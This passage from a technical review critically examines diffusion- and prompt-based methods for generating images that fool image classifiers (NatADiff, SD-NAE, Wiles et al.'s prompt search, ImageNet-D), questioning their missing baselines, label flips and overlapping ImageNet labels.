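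Images generated with a higher weight μ would transfer better, but Collins and colleagues found that they sometimes showed both objects or only the target. They kept μ low because such an image may no longer have its intended label. The wording of the prompt mattered less. Across eight versions of the prompt, including some with "next to" or "behind" in place of "and", the average ranged from 54.7% to 62.4%, with 150 images per version.

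### Do the images resemble natural errors?

Collins and colleagues argue that NatADiff's images resemble the natural errors in ImageNet-A. They measure this resemblance with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images in a neural network's features. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random targets, NatADiff's images had an FID of 77.3 to ImageNet-A, compared with 92.4 for plain guidance.

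The version that transfers best doesn't have this property. With similar targets, NatADiff scored 95.9, slightly worse than plain guidance at 92.7. The two-class prompt also had little effect on the score, which was 78.9 without it and 77.3 with it.

Two attacks that edit photographs, DiffAttack and ACA, had FID scores of 76.8 and 77.9 against ImageNet-A without using a two-class prompt. Collins and colleagues attribute these scores to the clean photographs already being close to ImageNet-A. Their results contradict this, because the clean photographs scored 94.7. Editing must have brought the images closer to ImageNet-A, perhaps partly by lowering their quality. NatADiff's FID is therefore weak evidence that it has reproduced the cause of natural errors.

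As further evidence, Collins and colleagues plotted images from 12 pairs of classes according to ResNet-50's internal features. NatADiff's images clustered between real photographs of the intended class and real photographs of the target class. But NatADiff had built these images to change ResNet-50's output, so a shift in the same network's features is to be expected. The plots would be more informative if they used the features of a classifier that the attack had not used, or included images from plain guidance for comparison.

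### What the success rates contain

The main experiment used three surrogates in turn and nine victims, five of them convolutional networks and four transformers. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images in each NatADiff run and measured attack success rates. Their published averages include the surrogate itself, on which nearly every attack succeeds, so leaving it out gives a better measure of transfer.

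| Attack (ResNet-50 as surrogate) | Starts from | Average on all nine | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Photograph | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| DiffAttack | Photograph | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| ACA | Photograph | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| Plain guidance, random target | Noise | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| Plain guidance, similar target | Noise | 45.7% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random target | Noise | 56.8% | 51.8% |
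| NatADiff, similar target | Noise | 68.2% | 64.3% |

With plain guidance and random targets, the generated images fooled most victim classifiers about one third of the time, whichever surrogate the attack had used. If the images really transferred, those made against ResNet-50 should have done especially well against ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family. They fooled it 32.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% for images made against Inception-v3 and 33.4% for those made against ViT-H, a large transformer.

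A simple explanation is that classifiers get about a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures "wrong" without any attack. Collins and colleagues do not report this baseline. Their results include a row for clean images, with an average error of 5.7%, but these are real photographs.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Collins and colleagues made 50 images against ViT-H with weaker guidance, at a strength of 20 instead of the main experiment's 100. ViT-H mislabelled 30% of them, and the other eight classifiers mislabelled 28.5% on average. The guidance seems to have had almost no effect even on ViT-H, which supplied the gradients, so most of these errors must have another cause. The two-class prompt was also in use and may account for some of them. With only 50 images, these rates are uncertain by several percentage points, but a baseline of roughly 30% looks plausible.

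Stable Diffusion may cause some of these errors by drawing the wrong thing. The prompt is only the name of the class, and ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a bird and the crane that lifts loads. If Stable Diffusion draws the machine when the intended class is the bird, a classifier that recognises the machine counts as fooled. Stable Diffusion may also draw the wrong breed of dog.

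Other experiments also suggest that the baseline depends on the generator and the classes. Dai and colleagues used a diffusion model that takes an ImageNet class label instead of text. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their targeted attack had success rates of 20.5% on ResNet-152, 14.9% on Inception-v3 and 17.6% on a DeiT transformer. The corresponding rates for plain guidance with Stable Diffusion were 32.1%, 35.0% and 32.8%. In Dai and colleagues' supplement, the attack fooled SENet only 10.0% of the time, so SENet's error on unguided images from their diffusion model was probably no higher than about 10%.

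Collins and colleagues again used Stable Diffusion for their tests on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. Images made with plain targeted guidance against a ResNet-50 fooled the two other classifiers 17.3% and 19.5% of the time, far less than on ImageNet. NatADiff with a random target still did clearly better, at 30.8% and 27.6%.

A baseline can also vary greatly between victim classifiers. Dai and colleagues' AutoAttack images, made against ResNet-50, fooled ViT-B 9.3% of the time and BEiT, another transformer, 45.3% of the time. For AdvDiff's targeted version, the rates were 17.8% and 78.8%. BEiT may do badly on the generator's images in general, but we can't separate that from transfer without its error rate on unattacked ones.

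A rough correction shows how much the missing baseline matters. If a victim gets a share e of the unguided images wrong, and a share a after the attack, the attack has changed the outcome for

(a − e) / (1 − e)

of the images that the victim would otherwise have got right. This assumes that guidance never turns an error into a correct answer. With e = 30%, NatADiff's 64.3% becomes 49%, and its 51.8% with random targets becomes 31%. Plain guidance drops to 13% with similar targets and 2% with random ones.

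ACA starts from photographs, which the same eight classifiers misclassify 5.7% of the time. Correcting for that baseline lowers ACA's figure from 49.6% to 47%. On this estimate, NatADiff still transfers far better than plain guidance, but its lead over ACA almost disappears. If NatADiff's true baseline were 20%, its corrected figure would be 55%.

### Transfer through damaged images

An image can also fool many classifiers because it has visible flaws. NatADiff's highest average, 73.2%, came from random targets with ViT-H as the surrogate. Collins and colleagues warn that visible artefacts inflate this result. They suspect that ViT-H separates unrelated classes so well that the diffusion model can't find a convincing image between them, and strong guidance damages the image instead. These images had an FID of 88.0 relative to ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 53.9 for images made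 with similar targets.

The damaged images fooled ResNet-50 70.7% of the time, although the attack had used a transformer as its surrogate. This could happen even if the two models share no shortcut, since any classifier may struggle with a picture that barely shows its subject. Collins and colleagues believe that only this version of the attack has the problem. Their image-quality measures support this for severe damage, but milder faults could still contribute to transfer in other versions.

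In a test described in the NatADiff paper's appendices, 22 people viewed 60 randomly selected NatADiff images made against ResNet-50, with both random and similar targets, and judged whether each contained the true class, the target class or neither. They chose the true class 91% of the time, the target 7% and neither 2%. If the same shares held in the main experiment, images that had changed class or become unrecognisable could explain only a small part of the 64.3%.

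The shares may well be different there. Collins and colleagues limited the check to 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000, because untrained people often can't tell similar breeds apart. The CLIP method, which has the highest transfer rate, tends to choose similar breeds as targets. Collins and colleagues don't report success rates for the 148 classes alone, so the 91% can't be combined with the 64.3% to give a valid success rate for transfer.

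### NatADiff in a later comparison

In their 2026 study of query-based attacks, Chen and colleagues tested NatADiff against eleven ImageNet classifiers. They averaged each classifier's accuracy over attacks that used the other models as surrogates, so the results include no white-box attacks.

| Attack | Starts from | Average accuracy left to the victims |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Photograph | 89.4% |
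| PI-FGSM | Photograph | 44.3% |
| S²I-FGSM | Photograph | 41.9% |
| DiffAttack | Photograph | 39.4% |
| ACA | Photograph | 38.6% |
| NatADiff | Noise | 34.3% |
| APA-SG | Photograph | 28.0% |
| APA-GC | Photograph | 17.7% |

NatADiff beat ACA by only about four percentage points, and both versions of APA, a newer diffusion attack on photographs, beat NatADiff. However, APA-GC produced lower-quality images, with an FID of 72.0 compared with 66.1 for NatADiff. This comparison also has no baseline for unguided images, so NatADiff's 34.3% success rate may again include images that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway.

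The victim classifiers' accuracy varied little on NatADiff's images, from 30.1% to 38.2%, but ranged from 28.4% to 47.7% on ACA's. NatADiff's narrower range would be expected if the classifiers relied on the same shortcuts, but also if its images didn't clearly show the intended class.

PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM perturb pixels without a generative model, using techniques designed to improve transfer, and their images caused errors more than half the time. The poor transfer of PGD and AutoAttack in Collins and colleagues' experiments therefore isn't typical of all perturbation attacks. However, PI-FGSM's images had the worst quality in the comparison, with an FID of 94.0, so its perturbations may not have been subtle.

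Chen and colleagues also tested whether features of a competing class can fool a classifier without any other attack. While reconstructing a photograph with a diffusion model, they added guidance towards the classifier's second-ranked class. ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of the images correctly, and ViT-B 88.8%. They applied the guidance only in the last 5 of 20 steps, when the layout was largely fixed, which may have limited the new features it could add. Adding the same guidance to their query-based changes to the latent lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 20.8% to 14.2%. As with NatADiff's two-class prompt, features of another class strengthened an attack that already worked by other means.

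## Can a text-to-image model be steered through its text input alone?

NatADiff changed the prompt, but it also used a classifier's gradient during sampling. An attacker can instead change only the text input and leave the sampling rule untouched. One method uses gradients from the victim classifier to adjust the numbers that represent a word. In the other, which needs no gradients, the attacker tries ordinary prompts until the victim starts to mislabel the images.

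### Adjusting the embedding of one word

Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its token embedding. A text encoder then combines the token embeddings into a single text embedding, which guides every denoising step. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes only the token embedding of the class name.

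Take the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat". The starting noise z, the other tokens and all the networks' weights stay fixed. The program adjusts the embedding of "cat" from its original value e to a new value e′ that minimises

L(f(G(z, e′)), t) + λ · R(e′, e),

where G(z, e′) is the generated image and f is the victim. The first term is low when the victim outputs the target class t. In an untargeted attack, it instead falls as the victim's confidence in "cat" falls. R measures the distance between the two embeddings, and λ sets its weight.

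The distance term is meant to keep the picture a cat. Lin and colleagues add that λ can often be zero if the search is short, because the embedding cannot move far in a few steps. Their searches had 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which with their optimiser limits the change in each number to roughly 0.02. As evidence that small changes are safe, they report that pictures kept their class when embeddings were shifted a short distance in a random direction. This evidence is only partial, because an attack shifts the embedding in a direction chosen to change the classifier's output.

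Lin and colleagues filtered their starting images more carefully than most. They generated 100 images for each of 100 random ImageNet classes and dropped every class on which the victim, a ResNet-50, scored below 90%. Only 25 classes remained. On the other 75, the victim misclassified more than a tenth of the images before any attack. This supports the suspicion that NatADiff's success rates include many errors that would have occurred without an attack, although Lin and colleagues used a smaller version of Stable Diffusion that produced images of 128 by 128 pixels. From the 25 classes they picked ten that are easy to recognise, such as broccoli, forklift and gorilla. For each of the ten they prepared 20 starting vectors whose images the victim classified correctly, giving 200 searches in all.

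The attack succeeded in 87 of the 200 searches (43.5%). The main text counts a search as a success if the victim misclassifies the image at any step, but the appendix also requires the image to show the intended class, which makes the figure a valid success rate. Lin and colleagues judged this themselves, knowing the intended class, and don't report how often they agreed. They call 43.5% a lower bound because an image that no longer shows broccoli, for example, may still be a genuine error if the victim also mislabels what it does show.

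Each search had up to 20 chances to succeed, so a fair comparison would be 20 fresh images from the same prompt. If the victim misclassifies 2.8% of unattacked images, the chance of at least one error among 20 is already about 43%. The ten classes had error rates of at most 10%, but Lin and colleagues don't report the exact rates or how many of those errors were valid. Steering may therefore have found errors no faster than generating fresh images. It did show that an image the victim classifies correctly can often be changed into one it misclassifies, which generating fresh images can't do.

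Adjusting the starting noise instead of the word worked in only 10% of searches, and adjusting the whole text embedding worked in 20%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the gradient weakens as it passes back through all the denoising steps to the noise, and that changes to the text embedding are partly wasted on tokens unrelated to the class. They also ran Song and colleagues' GAN search with BigGAN and reached a success rate of at most 14.0%, compared with Dai and colleagues' 96.8%. The set-ups differed in several ways, but one obvious reason for the gap is that Lin and colleagues, unlike Dai and colleagues, rejected images that had become nonsensical.

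*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) adds momentum to the optimisation, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. It reports a misclassification rate of 79%, a 35% improvement over the best earlier method. If that means 35 percentage points, the earlier method's rate was 44%, which would match SD-NAE's result. The real improvement may be smaller, because a misclassification rate is not a valid success rate.

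### Searching for readable prompts

An optimised embedding generally corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, so the attacker can't type it into a commercial image service and nobody can tell from it why the classifier failed. Ordinary prompts avoid both problems.

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) automates the search with Imagen, which turns text into images, and Flamingo, which describes images. The program starts with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and generates images until the victim has misclassified enough of them. Flamingo describes the misclassified images in short sentences about the subject, its position and the background. Each description becomes a new prompt, and the program measures whether its images cause more errors than those from the plain prompt.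 It then tests the sentences one at a time and drops adjectives to find the shortest prompt that still works.

The victim was again a ResNet-50. Wiles and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if the victim's top three classes included neither the correct class nor a closely related one. For each row below, they sampled until they had 20 images with the stated wrong answer.

| Shown class and wrong answer | Added sentence | Rate with plain prompt | Rate with added sentence | Increase |
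|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, snow leopard | The background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14 times |
| Fly, bee | It is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish, chainlink fence | It is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721 times |

The increases are very large, but the rates remain low. Even the best prompt in the table requires about 58 images to produce one crayfish that the victim classifier misclassifies as a fence. The plain prompts required far more, up to 9.1 million images for the cat.

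These baselines are also far below the 30% or so that seemed plausible for NatADiff's generator. Part of the difference comes from the lenient scoring, and part from the prompt, where a word in brackets such as "insect" prevents confusion between the two meanings of "fly". Imagen's pictures also seem easier to classify than photographs. The victim failed on 0.11% to 0.93% of the generated images of the three classes, but on 8% to 18% of the ImageNet test photographs.

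To test whether the prompts describe a weakness of the classifier or a quirk of Imagen, Wiles and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt with DALL·E 2, another text-to-image model. The classifier labelled none of the plain flies as bees, but it mislabelled nine of the flies on flowers that way. The effect was weaker on photographs from Google Image Search. Adding "on flower" raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to two out of 30, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled as fences from zero to four. Wiles and colleagues then tried 36 further pairs of classes on up to 100 photographs per prompt. The clearest result was for robins, which five ResNet-50 classifiers labelled as hummingbirds 1.1% of the time in general and 10.3% of the time in flight. For 30 of the pairs, the predicted confusion never occurred with either search query. Wiles and colleagues attribute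 this to the small number of photographs, which is reasonable for such rare errors, but most of the discovered failures remain unconfirmed on real images.

Other searches differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, look for combinations of attributes on which a classifier fails, such as an unusual colour in an unusual setting. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten options each for background, material, viewpoint and colour, there are 10,000 prompts per object, but about 100 well-chosen ones can include every pair of options. Metzen and colleagues draw on software testing, where such pairwise designs have long been used. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses Bayesian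 optimisation, in which a statistical model of the results so far guides the choice of the next prompt.

*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and alters the words of the most successful prompts. The algorithm needs no gradients, so it can work with commercial generators, and the attack transfers to Midjourney and DALL·E 3.

### ImageNet-D

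In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) searched exhaustively. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images from prompts that combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, such as "A backpack in the wheat field" and "A backpack made of leather".

Unusual settings alone caused few errors. A large CLIP model, which classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class, got 94% to 96% of the generated images right, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the images that four surrogate models all misclassified. Three were CLIP models and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers had tried one to eight surrogates. Each additional one made the remaining images harder for models not used in the selection, but the gain slowed after four.

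Selecting images that a classifier gets wrong also selects some in which Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing, so people had to remove those. Graduate students checked the images first. Workers on Mechanical Turk then answered two yes-or-no questions about a sample: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the object in the picture could be used as one. The second question was for cases such as a chair made of an odd material. Ten workers judged each image, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who rejected an obvious example, accepted a wrong object or answered differently when the same image came up again. Agreement among the remaining 679 workers was 91.09%.

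The finished set has 4,835 images, 3,764 of them with unusual backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues also report generating more than 111,000 images that the surrogates classified correctly, so at most about 4% of the images they generated ended up in the set.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
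| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 85.8% | 64.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

The last four are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Their scores are not comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues gave them only two options, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP had favoured most. The original LLaVA did no better than guessing, which would score 50%. It also uses the kind of CLIP network that helped select the images, so it was hardly an independent test.

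The low scores on ImageNet-D seem to come mostly from keeping only images that models misclassified, rather than from the images being generated. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the resulting set was even harder. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on it, LLaVA 41.4% and MiniGPT-4 65.2%, though mistakes in ImageNet's own labels may contribute to this. Generation is useful because it makes candidate images easy to produce in settings that photographers rarely capture.

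There seem to be no published ImageNet-D scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The newest model in Zhang and colleagues' results is LLaVA-NeXT, from early 2024, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since then. The set may well be much easier for current models, because it consists of mistakes made by older CLIP models and a ResNet-50. Similarly, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C, a test set of blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, no longer tests unfamiliar conditions, because models trained on web images have already seen most of its corruptions.

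New scores would also depend on how the question was asked. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) finds that wrong options that are easy to rule out inflate these models' scores on multiple-choice questions, and that discarding answers outside the given list also distorts the scores. ImageNet-D's wrong option is hard for CLIP to rule out, but a newer model that makes different mistakes might rule it out easily.

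### Prompts compared with gradients

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate attacks that use a diffusion model's gradients from those that use the model only to render pictures. SD-NAE belongs with AdvDiff in the first group, even though it changes only the text condition. It has to backpropagate through every denoising step, which took about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory and a minute per small image. *VENOM* (2025) can also start from a text prompt alone, but it adds adversarial guidance during sampling, so the prompt doesn't cause the misclassification by itself.

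An attacker searching for a readable prompt needs only the victim classifier's outputs and can use a generator they don't control. The prompt also suggests a cause that others can test, for example by photographing a crayfish in a net. An AdvDiff image that differs slightly from its unguided version offers no such hypothesis. The suggested cause may still be incomplete. Wiles and colleagues' program found that a green background made the classifier more likely to mistake Persian cats for snow leopards, but the confusion was five times as common when they tried cats walking in snow.

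The main drawback is low yield. Wiles and colleagues estimate that finding a single failure takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator and the victim classifier, while AdvDiff fools an undefended classifier almost every time. These figures overstate the gap, because AdvDiff's rate includes label flips and each of its images takes 1,000 denoising steps. An attacker can also reuse a good prompt, which took 58 images per success in the crayfish case. But this attacker must be able to check the victim's prediction before submitting an image, since more than 90% of the images of crayfish in nets would still count as correctly classified.

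The method also depends on the generator drawing what the prompt describes. Wiles and colleagues examined 2,000 Imagen pictures and found that 3.95% showed the wrong class and 1.45% showed something from a different family. These rates are low for an image generator, but such mistakes can make up a large share of the results when a search keeps only misclassified pictures. Suppose the classifier fails on 1% of the correctly drawn pictures and on all of those from a different family. Of 10,000 pictures, about 99 would be valid errors and 145 would be Imagen's mistakes, so about 60% of the apparent errors would be false. If the classifier's failure rate on correctly drawn pictures is 10%, as it might be with a well-chosen prompt, the share of false errors drops to 13%.

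Wiles and colleagues built two large sets of misclassified images from descriptions of ImageNet-A photographs. They generated up to 1,000 images per description and kept 12,332 that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified. Versions of the two networks retrained from a different random start still failed on 78% and 77% of these images, respectively, and models pretrained on more data failed on 39% to 61%. Shared weaknesses would produce this pattern, but so would images that don't show the intended object. Wiles and colleagues describe no human check of the full sets.

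Complicated prompts make a model more likely to fail to draw the requested object. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture contained the lemon but no saltshaker. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* presents an attack that causes this failure on purpose. The attack keeps the noun but alters the rest of the prompt, and it stops the model from drawing the object in 91.1% of cases. A search that rewards every apparent error by the classifier could drift towards prompts that leave out the object. Zhu uses CLIP to check that the images keep their meaning, but a CLIP check could reject some of the best attacks, because ImageNet-D consists of pictures that people recognise and CLIP gets wrong.

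### When is a test an attack?

A picture of a crayfish that ResNet-50 classifies as a fence belongs to the unrestricted set Aᵤ whether an attacker or a tester generated it. The terms researchers use don't settle whether a method is an attack or a test. Metzen and colleagues call their method PromptAttack, though they use it to find errors on rare groups of images. Lin and colleagues call their images adversarial but say their concern is not only deliberate attackers. Wiles and colleagues write about "bugs", but warn in an appendix that someone could use their method to get pictures past an online filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed go by purpose, and their survey excludes work that generates images for datasets with no adversarial aim.

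Because purpose is hard to verify, it is more useful to distinguish testing from attacking by what someone concludes from the images. A tester wants to know how often a classifier fails under stated conditions, so they must count every image generated under those conditions, including those classified correctly, whereas an attacker needs only the failures. By this standard, Wiles and colleagues' failure rates are test results. They repeated the sampling ten times for two of their prompts to check that the increase in failures wasn't a product of the search, and the classifier again labelled flies on flowers as bees about 0.6% of the time.

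Zhang and colleagues made ImageNet-D as a test set, but their selection method amounts to a transfer attack that filters images instead of steering their generation. They kept the images that four surrogate models misclassified and tried them on other models. The set can rank models, though it is somewhat biased against those that resemble the surrogates. But ResNet-101's 12.6% accuracy doesn't mean that it fails on seven out of eight objects in odd surroundings, because the selection had already removed nearly all the easy pictures.

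The generator's biases also matter more to a tester than to an attacker. Wiles and colleagues found that about 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. If colour affects the classifier, a failure rate measured on these pictures could be badly wrong for real crayfish. An attacker can use a blue crayfish as well as any other, provided that people still recognise it.

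## When does a generated image still belong to its intended class?

A generator may not draw the class that the attacker requests. If the attacker requests a burger and the classifier outputs "banana", the classifier may have misclassified a burger, or the generator may have drawn a banana. An attack with image x succeeds only if o(x) = y and f(x) ≠ y, where y is the intended class, o(x) is the human label and f(x) is the classifier's output. A program can check only the second condition.

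### Four things the picture may show

Suppose the intended class is "burger", the target class is "banana", and the classifier outputs "banana".

| What people see | Example | Is the classifier wrong? | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended class | A burger with an unusually yellow bun | Yes | Yes |
| The target class | A banana on a plate, with no burger | No | No, this is a label flip |
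| Both classes, or something in between | A burger beside a banana, or a curved yellow object with a filling | No, or people disagree | No |
| Nothing they can name | A brown and yellow smear | There is no right answer | No |

The attack success rate counts all four pictures as successes, while the valid success rate counts only the burger. In an untargeted attack, whichever wrong class the classifier outputs takes the place of the target. If the picture showed something else, such as a hot dog, the classifier would be wrong and the picture would belong to the unrestricted set Aᵤ, but the attacker would not have a misclassified burger.

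Raising μ, the weight of NatADiff's two-class prompt, can make the image show both objects or only the target. When Collins and colleagues raised μ while keeping the random seed fixed, the best value seemed to differ between pairs of classes.

The automatic measurements did not show that some pictures had changed class. As μ rose from 0 to 0.5, the success rate against the surrogate classifier increased from 95.2% to 98.5%. The FID relative to ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 67.7 to 61.7, meaning the images became more like real photographs. Both numbers improve when the attacker asks for a burger and gets a sharp picture of a banana.

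### How a few wrong pictures spoil the results

An attacker keeps only the images that the classifier labels as something other than the requested class. A generator's rare mistakes can therefore make up a large share of the apparent classifier errors, as in the Imagen example.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 unguided pictures of handwritten digits. It draws the wrong digit in 20 (2%), and the classifier reads all 20 correctly. The classifier misreads 30 of the other 980, which show the requested digit. The program therefore finds 50 disagreements between the requested digit and the classifier's answer, and 20 of these apparent classifier errors (40%) are the generator's mistakes.

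In general, if the generator draws the wrong class at a rate g and the classifier misreads correct pictures at a rate e, the generator's share of the disagreements is

g / (g + (1 − g) · e),

provided that the classifier reads the wrongly drawn pictures correctly. The share rises as the classifier improves:

| Classifier's errors on the 980 correct pictures | Disagreements | Share caused by the generator |
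|---|---|---|
| 300 | 320 | 6% |
| 30 | 50 | 40% |
| 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 1 | 21 | 95% |

The same generator can therefore give fairly reliable results against a weak classifier but nearly useless ones against an excellent classifier. The 40% in the example is realistic for an older generator. When Dunn and colleagues collected the disagreements from an unattacked GAN, workers rejected the requested label for about a third of them.

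Steering can make the problem worse, because a search for high confidence in the target class also favors label flips. Suppose in the example the classifier is at least 95% confident on all 20 wrongly drawn digits, but on only 5 of the 30 digits it misreads. If an attacker keeps only disagreements with at least 95% confidence, the share that are the generator's mistakes doubles from 40% (20 of 50) to 80% (20 of 25).

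This calculation only selects from existing pictures. A gradient search also changes them, so it can turn some of the 980 correct digits into label flips. In the one-dimensional example of diffusion guidance, raising the guidance scale from 10 to 100 reduced the share of valid errors from 67% to 10%.

Steering doesn't always have this effect. When the classifier disagreed with the intended class, the image still belonged to that class 66% of the time without Dunn and colleagues' attack and 80% of the time with it. This is apparently because the attack produced new classifier errors faster than it changed the actual class of the images. So whether steering helps or hurts depends on whether the classifier's answer or the image's class changes more easily.

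### Is the classifier the likelier culprit?

Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that the classifier's answer usually changes first. They use a theorem about linear functions and apply it to both networks:

1. Take a linear function with m inputs and n outputs. Its weights are independent random numbers, none larger in size than K. If every input moves by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most 4εK · √(m(m · log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm.
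2. This limit rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs.
3. Close to a given input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear function. The weights of that function form the network's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Song and colleagues assume that its entries are also bounded and independent.
4. A generator turns a few latent numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores.
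5. The generator should therefore be less sensitive to small changes in its input than the classifier.
6. If a small move in the latent vector makes the classifier stop answering y, the classifier has probably made a mistake and the picture still shows y.

Song and colleagues admit that they have not proved the step from linear functions to neural networks.

For 128 latent numbers, 784 pixels and 10 classes, setting ε to 0.1, K to 1 and δ to 0.01 gives a limit of about 14 for the generator and 161 for the classifier. Both are upper limits, so despite the gap between them, they don't rule out a generator that changes by nearly as much as its limit allows and a classifier that changes by far less than its own.

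The theorem is also weaker than a limit that doesn't use probability. If no weight exceeds K in magnitude and no input moves by more than ε, each of the m inputs can change an output by at most εK, so no output can change by more than εKm. This limit is 12.8 for the generator and 78.4 for the classifier. It holds whether or not the weights are independent, and it doesn't depend on the number of outputs. More outputs would reduce the average change if positive and negative weights balanced out, because no single change to the inputs could produce the largest change in every output at once, but the theorem doesn't assume this balance.

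The two limits also use different units, since one measures pixel values and the other measures class scores. On MNIST's scale from 0 to 1, an average pixel change of 12.8 is more than enough to turn every black pixel white, so this limit does not prevent a 3 from becoming an 8.

Trained networks also may not satisfy the assumption about the Jacobian. When a latent number controls the slant of a digit, all the pixels along a stroke change together, so their entries in the Jacobian are not independent. The two networks may also have very different values of K. If the generator's K were ten times the classifier's, its simple limit would be 128, above the classifier's 78.4, and the argument would support the opposite conclusion.

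The theorem also assumes that every input can vary freely, but an attacker who searches the latent space can't change the pixels freely. Near a given picture, changing the 128 latent numbers can move the image in at most 128 of 784 independent directions, so the classifier may be highly sensitive to a change that the generator can't make.

Even a correct comparison of pixel changes would not show which network made the mistake. Shifting a digit sideways changes many pixels but not its class, whereas Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. The argument also works only if the image showed the right class before the latent vector changed, so it doesn't cover the 20 digits in the example that the generator drew wrongly from the start.

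Song and colleagues' own results suggest that the number of dimensions explains little. In their attack on the Raghunathan classifier, workers accepted 96.8% of the pictures intended as 8s but only 48.3% of those intended as 1s. Both digits came from the same generator and went to the same classifier, so they had the same number of latent entries, pixels and scores.

Dai and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and blame the GAN search's label flips on its small number of latent dimensions. Their user study on MNIST partly supports them, since participants found more label flips from the GAN search than from AdvDiff. Song and colleagues' argument requires few latent dimensions, so it doesn't apply to a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, which starts from as many random numbers as the image has pixel values.

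The appendix offers a possible explanation for the valid images that workers had already confirmed. It is too weak to justify skipping the workers.

### Classes that overlap

So far, each image has had at most one correct class, as in Song and colleagues' definition. But images in ImageNet, the usual dataset for diffusion attacks, often have more than one.

Part of the reason is how ImageNet's creators collected the labels. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw an image with one proposed label and checked whether it was valid. They did not know the other classes and were instructed to ignore any other objects. An image of a desk could therefore enter the dataset labeled as a keyboard, a monitor or a mouse. Annotators were also likely to accept an object of a similar but different class, because they saw no alternative labels.

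ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a handful of such pairs as impossible to tell apart by meaning or appearance. If an attacker asks for sunglasses and the classifier outputs "sunglass", the program records a success even though the classifier made no identifiable mistake.

Several groups have relabelled all or part of ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set to measure these problems. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites one study that found more than one valid label for roughly 20% of 20,000 of the images, and another that put the share at 40% to 60% in a smaller sample. Estimates of wrong labels also vary widely. The same paper cites a rate of 5.83%, from a study in which crowd workers reviewed errors an algorithm had flagged, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates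 about 20%. The gap is too wide to treat either figure as settled, and it probably depends on what each count includes.

Ambiguous labels are more common among apparent errors than among images in general, for the same reason that the generator's mistakes are. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review of the errors that models still made on images with several valid labels. Nearly half of these apparent errors were valid alternative answers. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the failures, because human reviewers could readily identify about 40% of the errors that even the most advanced models made.

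Suppose the same proportion applied to the earlier example, with ImageNet classes in place of digits. Of the 50 disagreements, 20 would be the generator's errors, about 15 would be acceptable alternative answers from the classifier, and only 15, or 30%, would be genuine classifier errors. Generated pictures may well be ambiguous less often, since a prompt that names a single object tends to produce a picture of just that object. But NatADiff's prompt names two classes, which makes pictures with two valid labels more likely.

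Its "untargeted" version adds another risk, because it picks the target class whose name is most similar to the intended one. For "sunglasses", the most similar name is very probably "sunglass". Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause subtle confusions, such as mistaking one dog breed for another, which may make the attack seem less serious. They suggest letting the user choose a more distinct target from a ranked list of similar classes.

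One way to deal with overlapping classes is to let a picture have a set of correct labels, S(x), instead of a single label o(x). A from-scratch attack then succeeds if

y ∈ S(x) and f(x) ∉ S(x).

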